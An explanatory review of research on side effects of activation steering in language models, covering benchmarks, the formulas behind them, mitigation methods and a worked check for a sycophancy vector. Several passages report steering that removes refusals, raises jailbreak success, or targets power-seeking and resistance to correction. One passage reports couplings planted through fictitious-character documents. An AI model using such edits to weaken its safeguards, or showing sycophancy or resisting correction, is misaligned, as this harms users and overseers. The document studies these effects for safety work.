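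Chen and Arditi did their work on preventative steering in the Anthropic Fellows Program, so it is research Anthropic supported, not a description of how the company trains Claude. Amazon researchers contributed to the May 2026 study of synthetic data, which uses steering to generate harmful examples and trains a separate classifier to detect them. The activations of the model that serves users are not edited, so steering doesn't make its responses less coherent.

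## Measuring whether suppressing one behaviour shifts others

An edit that makes a model less sycophantic might also make it ruder or more likely to state falsehoods. To detect such side effects, researchers have to test the edited model on behaviours they didn't mean to change, then work out whether any change in score comes from the edit, chance or the grading.

### Anthropic's 2024 test on social bias

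Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure such shifts. It tested 29 sparse autoencoder features in Claude 3 Sonnet, all related to social bias or political ideology. The researchers added each feature's direction at strengths from −20 to 20 and measured general and medical knowledge, nine kinds of social bias, and opinions on abortion and immigration.

At strengths between −5 and 5, none of the features lowered the knowledge scores much, but beyond that range the scores fell sharply. Even within that range, some features changed behaviour in ways that were hard to predict from their labels. Strengthening a feature for discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the feature for immigration itself changed them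 by only 3.9%.

This is partly because an automated method labels each feature by the kind of text that activates it, which may not match the feature's effect on what the model writes. For example, a feature that responds to discussions of gender bias may make the model write more about gender, which a bias test could count as more bias.

Editing activations can also have beneficial side effects. Strengthening a feature for considering multiple perspectives reduced all nine kinds of bias, cutting age bias by 17%, without lowering accuracy on the bias questions. In a preliminary comparison, Anthropic found that prompting had side effects comparable to those of changing features, so side effects aren't unique to activation editing. The estimates are noisy because the researchers sampled only ten answers to each question.

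Whether a study finds side effects from an edit depends on what it counts as a side effect. Goyal and Daumé distinguish general specificity (fluency and unrelated abilities survive), control specificity (related behaviours survive) and robustness (those related behaviours also survive on unfamiliar inputs). A toxicity edit could leave a model's arithmetic intact but stop it from quoting an insult for a moderator, which would be a failure of control specificity. Anthropic's knowledge tests could detect only failures of general specificity.

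### How SteeringSafety scores an edit

SteeringSafety, a benchmark Siu and colleagues presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, applies five steering methods to three main models (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) and scores the steered models on 18 datasets. Two methods ablate a mean-difference direction, setting the component along it either to zero or to its average on examples without the behaviour. A third is contrastive activation addition. The other two find a direction with principal component analysis and add it at one layer or at several.

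The edits aim to reduce hallucination or bias. Hallucination includes contradicting a supplied text and inventing facts. Bias includes stereotyped answers to multiple-choice questions and agreement with toxic statements from ToxiGen. Reducing that agreement is the closest the benchmark comes to suppressing toxicity. As a stress test, the researchers also used edits that stop a model from refusing. They measured sycophancy with 110 DarkBench prompts but didn't try to suppress it.

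The first of the benchmark's two main measures is effectiveness, the share of the possible improvement that an edit achieves. If $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$ before the edit, $y_d'$ is the score afterwards, and $T$ is the set of datasets for the target behaviour, then

$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{d\in T}\frac{y_d' - y_d}{1-y_d}$$

A rise from 0.60 to 0.70 gains 0.10 out of a possible 0.40, so the effectiveness is 0.25. A rise from 0.90 to 0.925 also scores 0.25, because it gains 0.025 out of a possible 0.10.

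The second measure is entanglement, the root mean square drift on the set $O$ of all other datasets:

$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{d\in O}(y_d' - y_d)^2}$$

Suppose an edit shifts four other scores by −0.10, 0.02, 0 and −0.04. The squares add up to 0.012 and average 0.003, so entanglement, the square root of that average, is about 0.055. This is larger than the average size of the four shifts, 0.04, because squaring gives extra weight to the largest one. Entanglement isn't divided by headroom, so it stays in the same units as the scores.

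Squaring also removes the signs, so an edit that improves every other score can be as "entangled" as one that makes them all worse. Siu and colleagues therefore split the squared total into harmful and beneficial parts. In the example, the two negative drifts contribute 0.0116 of the 0.012, so 97% of the total is harmful. Across the benchmark, only 515 of the 990 drifts were harmful and 343 were beneficial, but the harmful share was 84.3%, so the harmful drifts were evidently larger on average.

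### What the edits changed

Edits targeting bias stayed below 20% effectiveness. Siu and colleagues suggest this is because the models already scored well on bias. But the measure accounts for limited room for improvement, so the remaining errors may be harder to correct.

Edits meant to reduce hallucination gave inconsistent results. They barely reduced invented facts in Gemma or Qwen. In Llama, two methods raised accuracy by about half, but from a very low starting point. Even the best edits produced correct answers to only about 15% of the validation questions, which fits the argument that an edit can't supply facts the model never learned. In some models, edits worked better against contradictions of a supplied text than against invented facts. One conditional edit reduced these contradictions by 54.5% in Gemma on passages that contained conflicting statements.

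The next table gives the average entanglement in percentage points. Social behaviours include sycophancy, favouring the developer's products, claiming human traits, and trying to keep users engaged. Honesty includes TruthfulQA and a test of whether the model distorts a user's opinion when rewording it. The moral judgement figures exclude political views.

| Behaviour measured | Hallucination edits | Bias edits | Edits that stop refusal |
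|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours | 4.2 | 3.7 | 12.9 |
| Moral judgement | 6.9 | 3.4 | 9.7 |
| Honesty | 3.1 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| Bias | – | – | 2.8 |
| Bias of the type not edited, or bias after a hallucination edit | 2.9 | – | – |
| Hallucination | – | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Refusal of harmful requests | 0.8 | 0.7 | – |
| Reasoning | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The two rows for bias cover the same tests, one for each kind of edit.

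Social behaviours were the most vulnerable overall, falling by up to 76%, but most of this came from the edits that stop refusal. Hallucination edits changed moral judgement more than social behaviours. Several studies cited by Ong, Sim and colleagues found that edits made for unrelated aims can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests, although the average change here was under one point.

Some of the drift in social behaviours may be chance, because each of the four tests has only about 110 prompts. Suppose that an edit changes the verdict on 10% of the prompts, half for the better and half for the worse. The expected drift is zero, but its standard deviation is

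$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10}{110}} \approx 0.030$$

or 3 points. Random changes of that size would account for about half of the squared drift after hallucination edits. They would also be harmful about half the time. The harmful share was 62% for hallucination edits and 67% for bias edits, not far above that level, but 99% for the edits that stop refusal. The evidence that hallucination and bias edits make social behaviours worse is therefore much weaker than the evidence for the edits that stop refusal.

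Two edits with the same target can have opposite side effects. In Llama, edits based on contrastive activation addition and principal component analysis both reduced invented facts. The principal component analysis edit also made the model contradict supplied texts less often, while the contrastive activation addition edit made it do so more often. Reducing one type of bias sometimes worsened the other.

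Edits targeting hallucination shifted Gemma's political answers up to 28% to the left and Llama's up to 25% to the right. The test asks the model to agree with either a left-leaning or a right-leaning opinion, but the edited models often chose neither. In the standard setting, 66.7% of Llama's answers and 35.1% of Gemma's were invalid. Siu and colleagues therefore compared the probabilities of the two permitted answers. The shifts are changes in those probabilities, and a user might never see them in Llama's text.

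Reasoning scores barely changed, with entanglement below 2% in every case. But the reasoning tests are multiple-choice, and the model answers with a single token. Izawa and colleagues found that scores on such a test can remain stable even after a model's longer answers have become incoherent, so this result is weak evidence that an edited model can still work through a problem in writing.

### Filtered, unfiltered and conditional edits

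Side effects also depend on how researchers choose the layer and the coefficient. In SteeringSafety's standard setting, a filter rejects any combination that changes the model's response to everyday instructions too much. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probability $p(t)$ of each possible next token $t$ before the edit with its probability $p'(t)$ afterwards:

$$D = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{p'(t)}$$

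The filter rejects a combination if the average $D$ exceeds 0.1. If two tokens each had a probability of 50%, a shift to about 71% and 29% would be barely within the limit.

Siu and colleagues compared these filtered edits with two alternatives. An unfiltered edit uses whichever combination suppresses the target best on validation data. A conditional edit also skips the filter but acts only on prompts whose activations are similar enough to a stored vector.

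Unfiltered edits were more effective against hallucination but often had more than twice the entanglement of filtered ones. Conditional edits were usually the most effective against hallucination and added only a little entanglement. They worked poorly for bias, because the bias questions resembled the everyday instructions used to set the condition, and the edit often acted when it shouldn't have. Conditional edits also still had side effects. One that reduced how often Llama contradicted supplied texts made it much more likely to agree with toxic statements and less accurate on moral questions.

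The researchers also divide effectiveness by entanglement to get a single score, which can favour edits that do very little. An edit with an effectiveness of 0.07 and an entanglement of 0.01 scores 7, while one with an effectiveness of 0.50 and an entanglement of 0.10 scores 5. One method scored above 7 for bias in both Gemma and Qwen despite its low effectiveness.

### Measuring 67 behaviours against one another

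SteeringSafety can show how a hallucination edit affects sycophancy, but not the reverse, because it includes no sycophancy edit. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measures effects in both directions for a much longer list of 67 behaviours, most of them ordinary assistant habits such as giving examples, asking for clarification or writing tests for code.

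For each of 67 behaviours, the study computed a mean-difference direction from about 50 pairs of prompts. It then steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B along each direction at five strengths, from negative to positive. Four samples for each of 96 prompts at every strength gave about 128,000 responses per model. Gemma-4-31B rated each response on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

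To measure how steering behaviour $i$ affects behaviour $j$, they fitted a straight line to the ratings of $j$ as the coefficient for $i$ increased, and averaged the slope over the prompts. If $M_{ij}$ is the average slope and $w_i$ is the width of the range of coefficients, the effect is

$$\Delta_{ij} = w_i M_{ij}$$

For example, a slope of 5 over a range from −0.05 to 0.05 gives an effect of half a rating point. The range for each behaviour stops where the text starts to degenerate, so few of the effects should be due to incoherent output.

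Steering one behaviour had a statistically significant effect on another in 33% to 50% of the pairs, depending on the model. Each steered behaviour changed about 22 to 33 others. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for a random direction. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised the rating for initiative by 1.09 points. Steering towards initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent affected nine.

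One axis accounted for about 64% of the variance in the edits' effects. It ranged from short, punchy responses to longer ones with more initiative, examples and step-by-step explanation. An edit for almost any behaviour could move a response along this axis.

The method fits one slope to both suppression and amplification, so it assumes that their side effects are equal and opposite. A straight line fitted poorly in 12 to 23% of cases, compared with the 5% expected by chance, but the curvature was usually small.

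### Why similar directions are a poor guide

Ong and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of the variance in side effects, even when they used the best of several adjusted versions for each model. Researchers commonly use this measure to check for side effects, assuming that a low value means little interference.

One reason is that cosine similarity is the same in both directions, while side effects often aren't. Among pairs where each behaviour significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26% of cases. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Perhaps a thorough answer has room for caveats, but adding many caveats leaves less room for detail.

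A toy example shows how this can happen. Let $v_A$ and $v_B$ be the steering directions for two behaviours, and let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients that describe how the later layers turn small changes in the activation into each behaviour. Steering towards A changes B by about $g_B\cdot v_A$, while steering towards B changes A by about $g_A\cdot v_B$. Take

$$v_A = (1,0),\quad v_B = (0,1),\quad g_A = (1,-0.5),\quad g_B = (0.5,1)$$

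Adding $v_A$ raises behaviour A by 1 and behaviour B by 0.5. Adding $v_B$ raises B by 1 but lowers A by 0.5. The two steering directions have a cosine similarity of zero, yet adding either one changes both behaviours.

### Forecasting side effects before an edit

Measuring every pair takes a lot of computing, so Ong and colleagues tried to predict the effects from text written by the unedited model. They recorded activations from 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary responses at two layers: the one where they would add the steering vector, and another four or five layers later. They then fitted a matrix $W$ that predicts the later activation from the earlier one, and trained a probe $r_j$ on the later layer to predict the rating for each behaviour $j$. The forecast for steering along $v_i$ is

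$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (W v_i)\cdot r_j$$

The matrix estimates the form the added vector will have when it reaches the later layer, and the probe estimates how that change will affect behaviour $j$. A positive result predicts amplification and a negative one predicts suppression. Unlike cosine similarity, the forecast can differ between $i\to j$ and $j\to i$, because it uses a steering vector for one behaviour and a probe for the other.

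The table compares this forecast with plain cosine similarity on held-out steering directions. The rank correlation measures how well each method orders an edit's side effects, from the most suppressed behaviour to the most amplified. The percentages cover the tenth of effects that each method predicted to be largest.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
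| Rank correlation, cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Highest correlation that measurement noise allows | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Correct direction, forecast | 68% | 78% | 71% |
| Correct direction, cosine similarity | 66% | 75% | 67% |

Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50 to 58% of the time. The forecast clearly beats that, but its lead over cosine similarity at predicting direction is small enough to be due to chance in all three models. The forecast is better than cosine similarity at ranking the effects, and it also covers behaviours that have no working steering vector.

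The forecast also misses most of the large effects. The tenth of effects it flagged included only 18 to 23% of the largest ones. The size of an effect depends mainly on which behaviour is affected, so averaging how much each behaviour changed under other edits identified the largest effects better. That average requires measurements from edited models, which the forecast is meant to avoid.

These correlations cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could detect reliably. Across all 67 behaviours, the forecast's correlation fell to between 0.22 and 0.30. An engineer could use the forecast to decide which side effects to test first, but a forecast of no change is weak evidence that an edit is safe.

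### Why side effects happen

Siu and colleagues hypothesise that these side effects may come from superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap slightly. Nobody has isolated the overlapping features behind a particular side effect.

Cosine similarity between directions doesn't explain most side effects, although it should if the simplest form of the superposition account is right. Ong and colleagues found that the effects had only about five effective dimensions, compared with 23 to 26 after they shuffled the data, whereas accidental overlaps should produce many unrelated patterns. Superposition could still matter if the overlap lies in how later layers read the activations, as in the toy example.

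Shared style explains this small number of patterns better. If many contrast pairs differ in how much the assistant elaborates, their directions will all change elaboration and everything that depends on it. But 43% to 50% of the individual effects came mostly from something else. In the two Gemma models, the main pattern accounted for 67 to 71% of the effects overall but only 41 to 43% of the effects on core safety behaviours. Style is therefore a weaker explanation for the effects on safety, which matter most here.

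A model may also have learned to associate two behaviours with the same kind of character. Kelkar and colleagues cite Shah and colleagues, who found that a persona's agreeableness correlated with its sycophancy at up to 0.87. Training text could create such links, and Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) created some deliberately in *Behavioral Couplings* by training models on 1,000 documents about a fictitious character, mixed with ordinary web text. One such character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships.

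After reading the documents, the models neither explained science like a rubber duck nor urged users to let friendships lapse. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on only the first behaviour, and the models began to show the second too. Across three characters and two models, the second behaviour appeared in 23% to 93% of test responses. It never appeared in models that had the same fine-tuning without the documents. Activation steering towards the first behaviour could also bring out the second.

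The links could also form chains. When one set of documents paired behaviours A and B and another paired B and C, fine-tuning on A produced C in 64% to 100% of responses, although no document mentioned A and C together. Such a side effect would be hard to trace to its source. But all these experiments strengthened a behaviour, so they don't show that suppressing one linked behaviour would suppress the other.

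Some apparent side effects come from how the behaviour is tested. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, steering towards sycophancy seemed to reduce it on two-choice questions because the edit pushed the model towards one answer letter. This push disappeared when the researchers steered only the assistant's part of the conversation, leaving a small effect in the expected direction in two models and none in a third. An overall score can also hide which outputs changed. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that bias edits suppressed stereotypes in pretrained models but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned ones.

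The main pattern in the 67-behaviour study could also have been an artefact if the judge gave longer responses higher ratings on many behaviours. Ong and colleagues found that the largest shared pattern explained only 9 to 10% of the variation in ratings of the unedited models' responses, and that adjusting the ratings for length didn't weaken the main pattern in the steering effects. The judge is therefore unlikely to have created the main pattern.

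Individual ratings are less reliable. A second judge model agreed closely with the first, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but two language models can share a bias. One of the researchers also rated examples of 15 behaviours by correcting a language model's drafts, and the judge met the preset standard of agreement with these ratings on only four behaviours. In SteeringSafety, GPT-4o's verdicts on social behaviours agreed less well with people than the graders for its other tests did. The responses were also cut off after 64 tokens, so an edit that only delays a sycophantic remark could look like an improvement.

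### What the studies show about the four categories

The 67 behaviours don't include sycophancy, toxicity, misinformation or self-harm by name. Some are related, such as resisting a user's false premise, correcting misconceptions, showing empathy and recognising when to refer someone to a specialist or an emergency service. The study is good evidence that side effects are common and often go in unexpected directions, but it doesn't show how much a toxicity edit would change sycophancy.

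SteeringSafety gives more direct evidence on hallucination edits and, through ToxiGen, on agreement with toxic statements. The clearest known side effect of sycophancy edits is still that models agree less with correct statements, as Buchan found.

Tang and colleagues measured how steering with sycophancy and hallucination vectors affected compliance with harmful requests. Adding the hallucination vector during fine-tuning made all three of their models much less compliant, and changed refusal more than it changed hallucination. The fine-tuning data had probably weakened refusal, so the steering may mostly have preserved it. Adding the sycophancy vector changed the safety scores only slightly, and whether they rose or fell depended on the model and the benchmark.

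None of these studies edited a model to suppress self-harm content. The elaboration pattern suggests that an edit that reduces flattery by shortening replies might also remove the follow-up questions and offers of help that a person in distress needs, so this risk is worth testing for.

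## Limiting side effects and checking an edit before use

The simplest way to limit side effects is to edit less often. If that isn't enough, the next options, roughly from least to most effort, are editing fewer parts of each activation, changing the vector, and retraining the model to tolerate it.

### Editing only when a condition is met

The DSAS gate scales an edit up or down for each token. Conditional activation steering (2025) instead applies the full edit if the activation aligns closely enough with a stored direction, and no edit otherwise.

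A classifier that reads the whole prompt can also determine whether to apply the edit. *Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2024) tested two on Llama-2-7B-chat. A logistic probe on the model's own activations passed 80% of ordinary requests as safe and flagged 67% of the prompts in a test of harmful requests. Llama Guard 2, a separate moderation model, passed all the ordinary requests and flagged 70% of the prompts in the harmful-request test, but roughly doubled the memory needed.

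The probe's false alarms matter because most requests are harmless. If 5% of requests were harmful, the probe would correctly flag 3.4% of all requests and wrongly flag 19%, so 85% of the edits would affect harmless requests.

A threshold that suits one model may not suit another. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) compared how easily probes detect sycophantic and correct steps in a model's reasoning. The gap was 13.5 percentage points in one model but only 3.1 to 6.3 points in the others. In those other models, an aggressive threshold could make the model abandon valid reasoning.

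Gates are also likely to fail on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and general benchmarks contain few of these. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tests edits using harmful requests that a model had answered. For each request, a language model wrote 19 variants with the same intent, five harmless prompts with the same structure, and five harmless prompts that reused the key words. A precise edit makes the model refuse the original request and its variants but still answer the ten harmless prompts.

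Canesse and colleagues tested four steering methods, including conditional activation steering. They found that a model could refuse many harmless requests that resemble harmful ones while its MMLU accuracy stayed almost the same. Their requests concern weapons, hacking and crime, but the design would suit other categories. For a self-harm edit, the harmless requests should include questions about supporting a friend.

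### Editing fewer components

Even when a gate opens for good reason, the edit still changes every number in the activation. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, add two masks that decide which numbers to change:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, g(h)\,\big(m_{\text{fixed}} \odot m_{\text{current}}(h)\big) \odot v$$

Here $g(h)$ is the gate's value, the masks contain only zeros and ones, and $\odot$ multiplies lists entry by entry. The fixed mask keeps a number only if its values differ reliably between toxic and harmless text. With 700 examples of each, the number's AUROC must be below about 0.39 or above 0.61. The other mask keeps a number only if its current value is more typical of toxic text. If a number averages 2 on toxic text and 0 on harmless text, with equal spread, the boundary between the two is 1, so the edit would change a value of 1.4 but not one of 0.3.

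Without an edit, 6.52% of Gemma-3-4B's continuations were toxic. The DSAS gate lowered this to 3.52%, and adding the masks lowered it to 0.48%, within the same limit on lost ability. With conditional activation steering, the masks lowered the rate from 3.70% to 2.14%, and MMLU scores and perplexity barely changed. Fereidouni and colleagues credit most of the gain to the mask that depends on the current value. That holds for conditional activation steering in Qwen3-1.7B, but in Gemma the fixed mask alone gave a slightly lower rate than the value-dependent mask alone (2.78% compared with 3.06%).

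The masks, like a gate, probably won't stop the edit from affecting quotations of abuse. Another way to change less is to edit a few attention heads instead of the whole residual stream.

### Constraining the direction

*Don't Lose Focus* traces some of the lost ability to attention. An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each token it can attend to, and gives more attention to tokens with higher dot products. If an edit adds $\lambda r$ to the query, the gap between the scores of tokens $a$ and $b$ changes by

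$$\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{d}}\; r\cdot(k_a - k_b)$$

where $k_a$ and $k_b$ are the keys and $d$ is their number of dimensions. In contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of the attention, and steering often diverted attention away from them. One steered model claimed that a maths problem didn't give the price of a pizza, although it did.

An engineer could prevent all such shifts by making $r$ orthogonal to every difference between keys. But an edit to the queries works only by changing attention, so this would remove its effect too. Key-orthogonal projection instead protects the balance between the important tokens and the rest. It collects the key differences between these two groups on ordinary tasks, finds the main directions $U$ among them, and removes those directions from the vector:

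$$\tilde r = (I - UU^{\top})\,r$$

If $U$ contained only $(1, 0, 0)$, $r = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ would become $(0, 0.8, 0)$. The method applies this correction only to the 20% of heads where the original vector disturbs attention most.

The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. As before, the ARC and GSM8K scores are averages over four edits.

| Method | TruthfulQA | ARC | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 46.1% | 66.3% | 75.2% |
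| Query steering | 66.1% | 34.2% | 22.5% |
| Query steering with key-orthogonal projection | 65.9% | 65.0% | 66.6% |
| Conditional activation steering | 58.2% | 40.5% | 41.8% |

The projection kept nearly all the gain in truthfulness and avoided most of the damage. It also reduced the loss of accuracy when the model had to find a fact hidden in 16,000 tokens. Accuracy was 97.8% without an edit, 72.6% with query steering and 88.2% with the projection. The method is hard to extend to the residual stream, where an edit changes queries, keys and everything else the layer computes.

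Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, propose a constraint that does apply to the residual stream. If $h$ is the original activation and $x$ the edited one, both scaled to length 1, they define the damage as

$$(x-h)^{\top}\,\Sigma\,(x-h)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ measures how strongly each direction appears in ordinary activations. A shift of 0.1 has a damage penalty of 0.04 along a direction with a value of 4, but 0.01 along one with a value of 1. The method finds the $x$ with the smallest penalty that has the required cosine similarity with the target direction.

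In Qwen2.5-14B, the correlation between this measure of damage and accuracy was stronger than −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. But stronger edits both raise the damage and lower accuracy, so a cruder measure, such as the distance between $x$ and $h$, might have predicted accuracy almost as well.

The method also barely improved on a plain rotation that keeps the activation's length. Average accuracy differed by at most 0.3 points in four models, and steering success by at most about two points. Most of the advantage over adding a vector therefore seems to come from preserving the length. All these edits made models comply with harmful requests, so the results provide little evidence about suppression.

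### Why orthogonal vectors still interfere

Another constraint is to make the vectors for different behaviours orthogonal. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested this with the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They steered two 8-billion-parameter models towards and away from each trait and had a judge model rate all five traits from 1 to 5. The table shows their results averaged over the five edits.

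| Model and vectors | Difference in the target trait | Largest difference in another trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Llama, orthogonal | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Mistral, original | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Mistral, orthogonal | 2.3 | 2.2 |

Removing all the overlap between the vectors reduced the largest side effect only slightly. It also seemed to make the text less fluent. When steering towards openness, fluency was about 4.4, compared with 5.0 in an earlier study that used the original vectors.

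*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* found that making steering vectors orthogonal hardly changed behaviour. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), no two vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.086, yet steering one trait still changed others.

Side effects aren't always this large. In *PERSONA* (2026), a vector for nervousness raised the nervousness score from 13.0 to 96.8 but raised the carelessness score only from 2.8 to 18.2.

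A side effect depends on the affected behaviour's gradient, not on its steering vector. In the toy example from the previous section, $v_A = (1, 0)$ and $v_B = (0, 1)$ are orthogonal, but B's gradient is $g_B = (0.5, 1)$. To leave B unchanged, an engineer has to remove the part of $v_A$ that lies along this gradient:

$$v_A - \frac{g_B\cdot v_A}{\lVert g_B\rVert^2}\,g_B = (1,0) - 0.4\,(0.5,\,1) = (0.8,\,-0.4)$$

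The new vector has no effect on B and still raises A by 1, given A's gradient of $(1, -0.5)$. But its cosine similarity with $v_B$ is −0.45, so the vector that avoids the side effect is not the one orthogonal to $v_B$. In a real model, the gradient also changes between inputs.

Interference between features also depends on how often they are active together. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) shows that for features that are either on or off, interference equals their cosine similarity multiplied by the probability that both are on. Two features with a similarity of 0.3 that are both on 1% of the time would interfere less (0.003) than two with a similarity of 0.05 that are both on half the time (0.025).

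Some behaviours also overlap in ordinary language. A sociable answer tends to sound less anxious, so a judge may rate it lower for neuroticism regardless of which vector produced it.

### Removing the part that harms safety

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, an ICML paper, choose what to remove by its effect on the output. They start with a vector that makes a model easier to trick into answering harmful requests, and search for a direction $\hat r$ of length 1 to remove from it:

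$$v^{*} = v - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} v$$

The search makes the steered model at least as likely as the unedited model to begin a refusal on harmful prompts, under two limits. The output must stay close to what the original vector produces on prompts that call for the target behaviour, and the model must not become more likely to refuse harmless prompts. The search gives a limit more weight whenever the current direction violates it.

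The vectors targeted willingness to accept correction, power-seeking and self-awareness. The table shows how often attacks on the models' safety training succeeded, averaged over these behaviours and seven kinds of attack.

| Edit | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Vector without the refusal direction | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
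| Vector without the learned direction | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the learned direction helped much more than removing the known refusal direction, and it also worked against three kinds of attack that the search hadn't used. The corrected vectors had 88% to 113% of the original vectors' effect on the target behaviour, depending on the model, averaged over adding and subtracting them. Compared with the unedited model, refusals of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts rose by at most 1.0 point when Li and Kasneci added the corrected vectors, and by at most 3.2 points when they subtracted them.

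Both limits were necessary. In one test on Llama, dropping the limit on refusals raised refusals of harmless prompts by 13.2 points, and dropping both raised them by 50.4 points.

The attack rates in the table are for adding the vectors. Subtracting the original vectors mostly made attacks on the Qwen models less successful, but several attacks on Llama became more successful whether the vectors were added or subtracted. Anyone who suppresses a behaviour by subtracting a vector therefore has to measure safety with the vector subtracted. The same method could in principle protect other behaviours, such as agreement with true statements, but would need a new measure to optimise.

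### Training a model to tolerate steering

Stickland and colleagues had tried changing the model itself in 2024. Their method, KL-then-steer, fine-tunes a model so that steering hardly changes its answers to ordinary prompts. For random steering vectors $v$ and ordinary prompts $x$, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_v(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $p_v$ gives the steered model's next-token probabilities and $p$ the original model's. Steering still affects unusual prompts, such as attacks, because the training doesn't cover them.

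Steering Llama-2-7B-chat strongly enough to cut one attack's success rate from 92% to 74% also lowered its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, from 6.53 to 4.67. A retrained version of the model scored 5.17 at the same steering strength and attack success rate. Steering the retrained version against sycophancy made it choose the user's suggested answer 45% less often and answer more accurately. But ordinary steering worked about as well against attacks, without retraining, when Llama Guard 2 was used to decide when to steer.

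Later methods, including the masks and projections above, mostly leave the weights alone, so an operator can change or remove the edit without retraining.

### Comparing outputs before and after

All these methods protect behaviours that someone chose in advance. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that searches for changes nobody thought to test for.

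The pipeline groups prompts by subject and has the original and changed models answer each one. For every group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes a hypothesis about how the models differ. Another language model then sees the hypothesis and a new answer, without knowing which model wrote the answer, and scores from 0 to 100 how well it fits the description of each model. The pipeline keeps the hypothesis only if these scores separate the models better than chance, after a correction meant to limit false discoveries to about 5% of accepted hypotheses.

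Pope and colleagues gave a model hidden instructions to adopt one of 36 personas. The pipeline identified the persona in every run, even though it used only prompts written for other personas.

Researchers changed ten facts in the weights of Llama 3 8B. A standard persona benchmark showed almost no change, but it only compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first word of an answer, so it can't detect changes that appear later. In longer answers, the edited model often drifted to the topics of Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, and one of the new facts involved Albania's capital. The model also turned ordinary prompts into questionnaires and was more likely to justify harm or deception.

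The choice of prompts matters as much as the method. In a Llama 2 model trained to forget Harry Potter, none of the 135 hypotheses from persona prompts passed, but about ten of the 50 from prompts on real people and other subjects did. Those that passed described blanks, vague answers and factual errors.

A hypothesis that passes helps tell the models apart, but some of its details may be wrong. The pipeline can also miss rare failures, and none of the three published case studies includes a steering vector. But it is inexpensive, since a run with 200 hypotheses costs roughly $18, or about $0.09 each.

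### A worked check for a sycophancy vector

Suppose a team plans to subtract a sycophancy vector from an 8-billion-parameter chat model. Before looking at any results, it fixes the layer, the coefficient and the tokens to edit, and sets the limits below. The results are invented, and the right limits depend on how people will use the model. "Could" refers to the 95% confidence interval.

| Step | Test | Example result | Stop if |
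|---|---|---|---|
| Target rate | An objection to each of 400 correct answers | Model gives in 40% → 20% of the time | The fall could be under 10 points |
| True statements | 500 correct claims by users | Agreement 96.0% → 95.4% | The loss could exceed 3 points |
| Other three categories | Toxicity prompts, factual questions, 300 messages about self-harm | No clear change; no reply encourages self-harm | Any category clearly worsens, or any reply encourages self-harm |
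| General ability | 1,300 maths problems with written solutions | 75.2% → 74.6% correct | The loss could exceed 3 points |
| Coherence | 200 pairs of long replies, compared blind | Edited reply worse in 22, better in 18 | The edited replies are clearly worse, or repetition appears |
| Random directions | 20 random vectors of equal length, on the target test | Rate changes by −4 to +5 points | Any random vector matches the real one |

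The target rate is Genadi and colleagues' sycophancy rate, measured on the same questions before and after the edit. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites evidence that a vector can work on some inputs and have the opposite effect on others, so the team should also count the questions where the edit causes a new capitulation. If the edit prevents 92 capitulations and causes 12 new ones, the net fall is 20 points, with an interval of about 15 to 25. The team should also check that the model still accepts valid corrections.

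**True statements.** The team should run this test with both a friendly and a neutral system prompt, because Buchan found a much larger loss under the neutral one. If the edited model rejects six true statements it used to accept and accepts three it used to reject, the net loss is 0.6 points and could be as high as 1.8. If it rejects 18 instead of six, the net loss is 3.0 points and could be as high as 4.8, so the team should stop.

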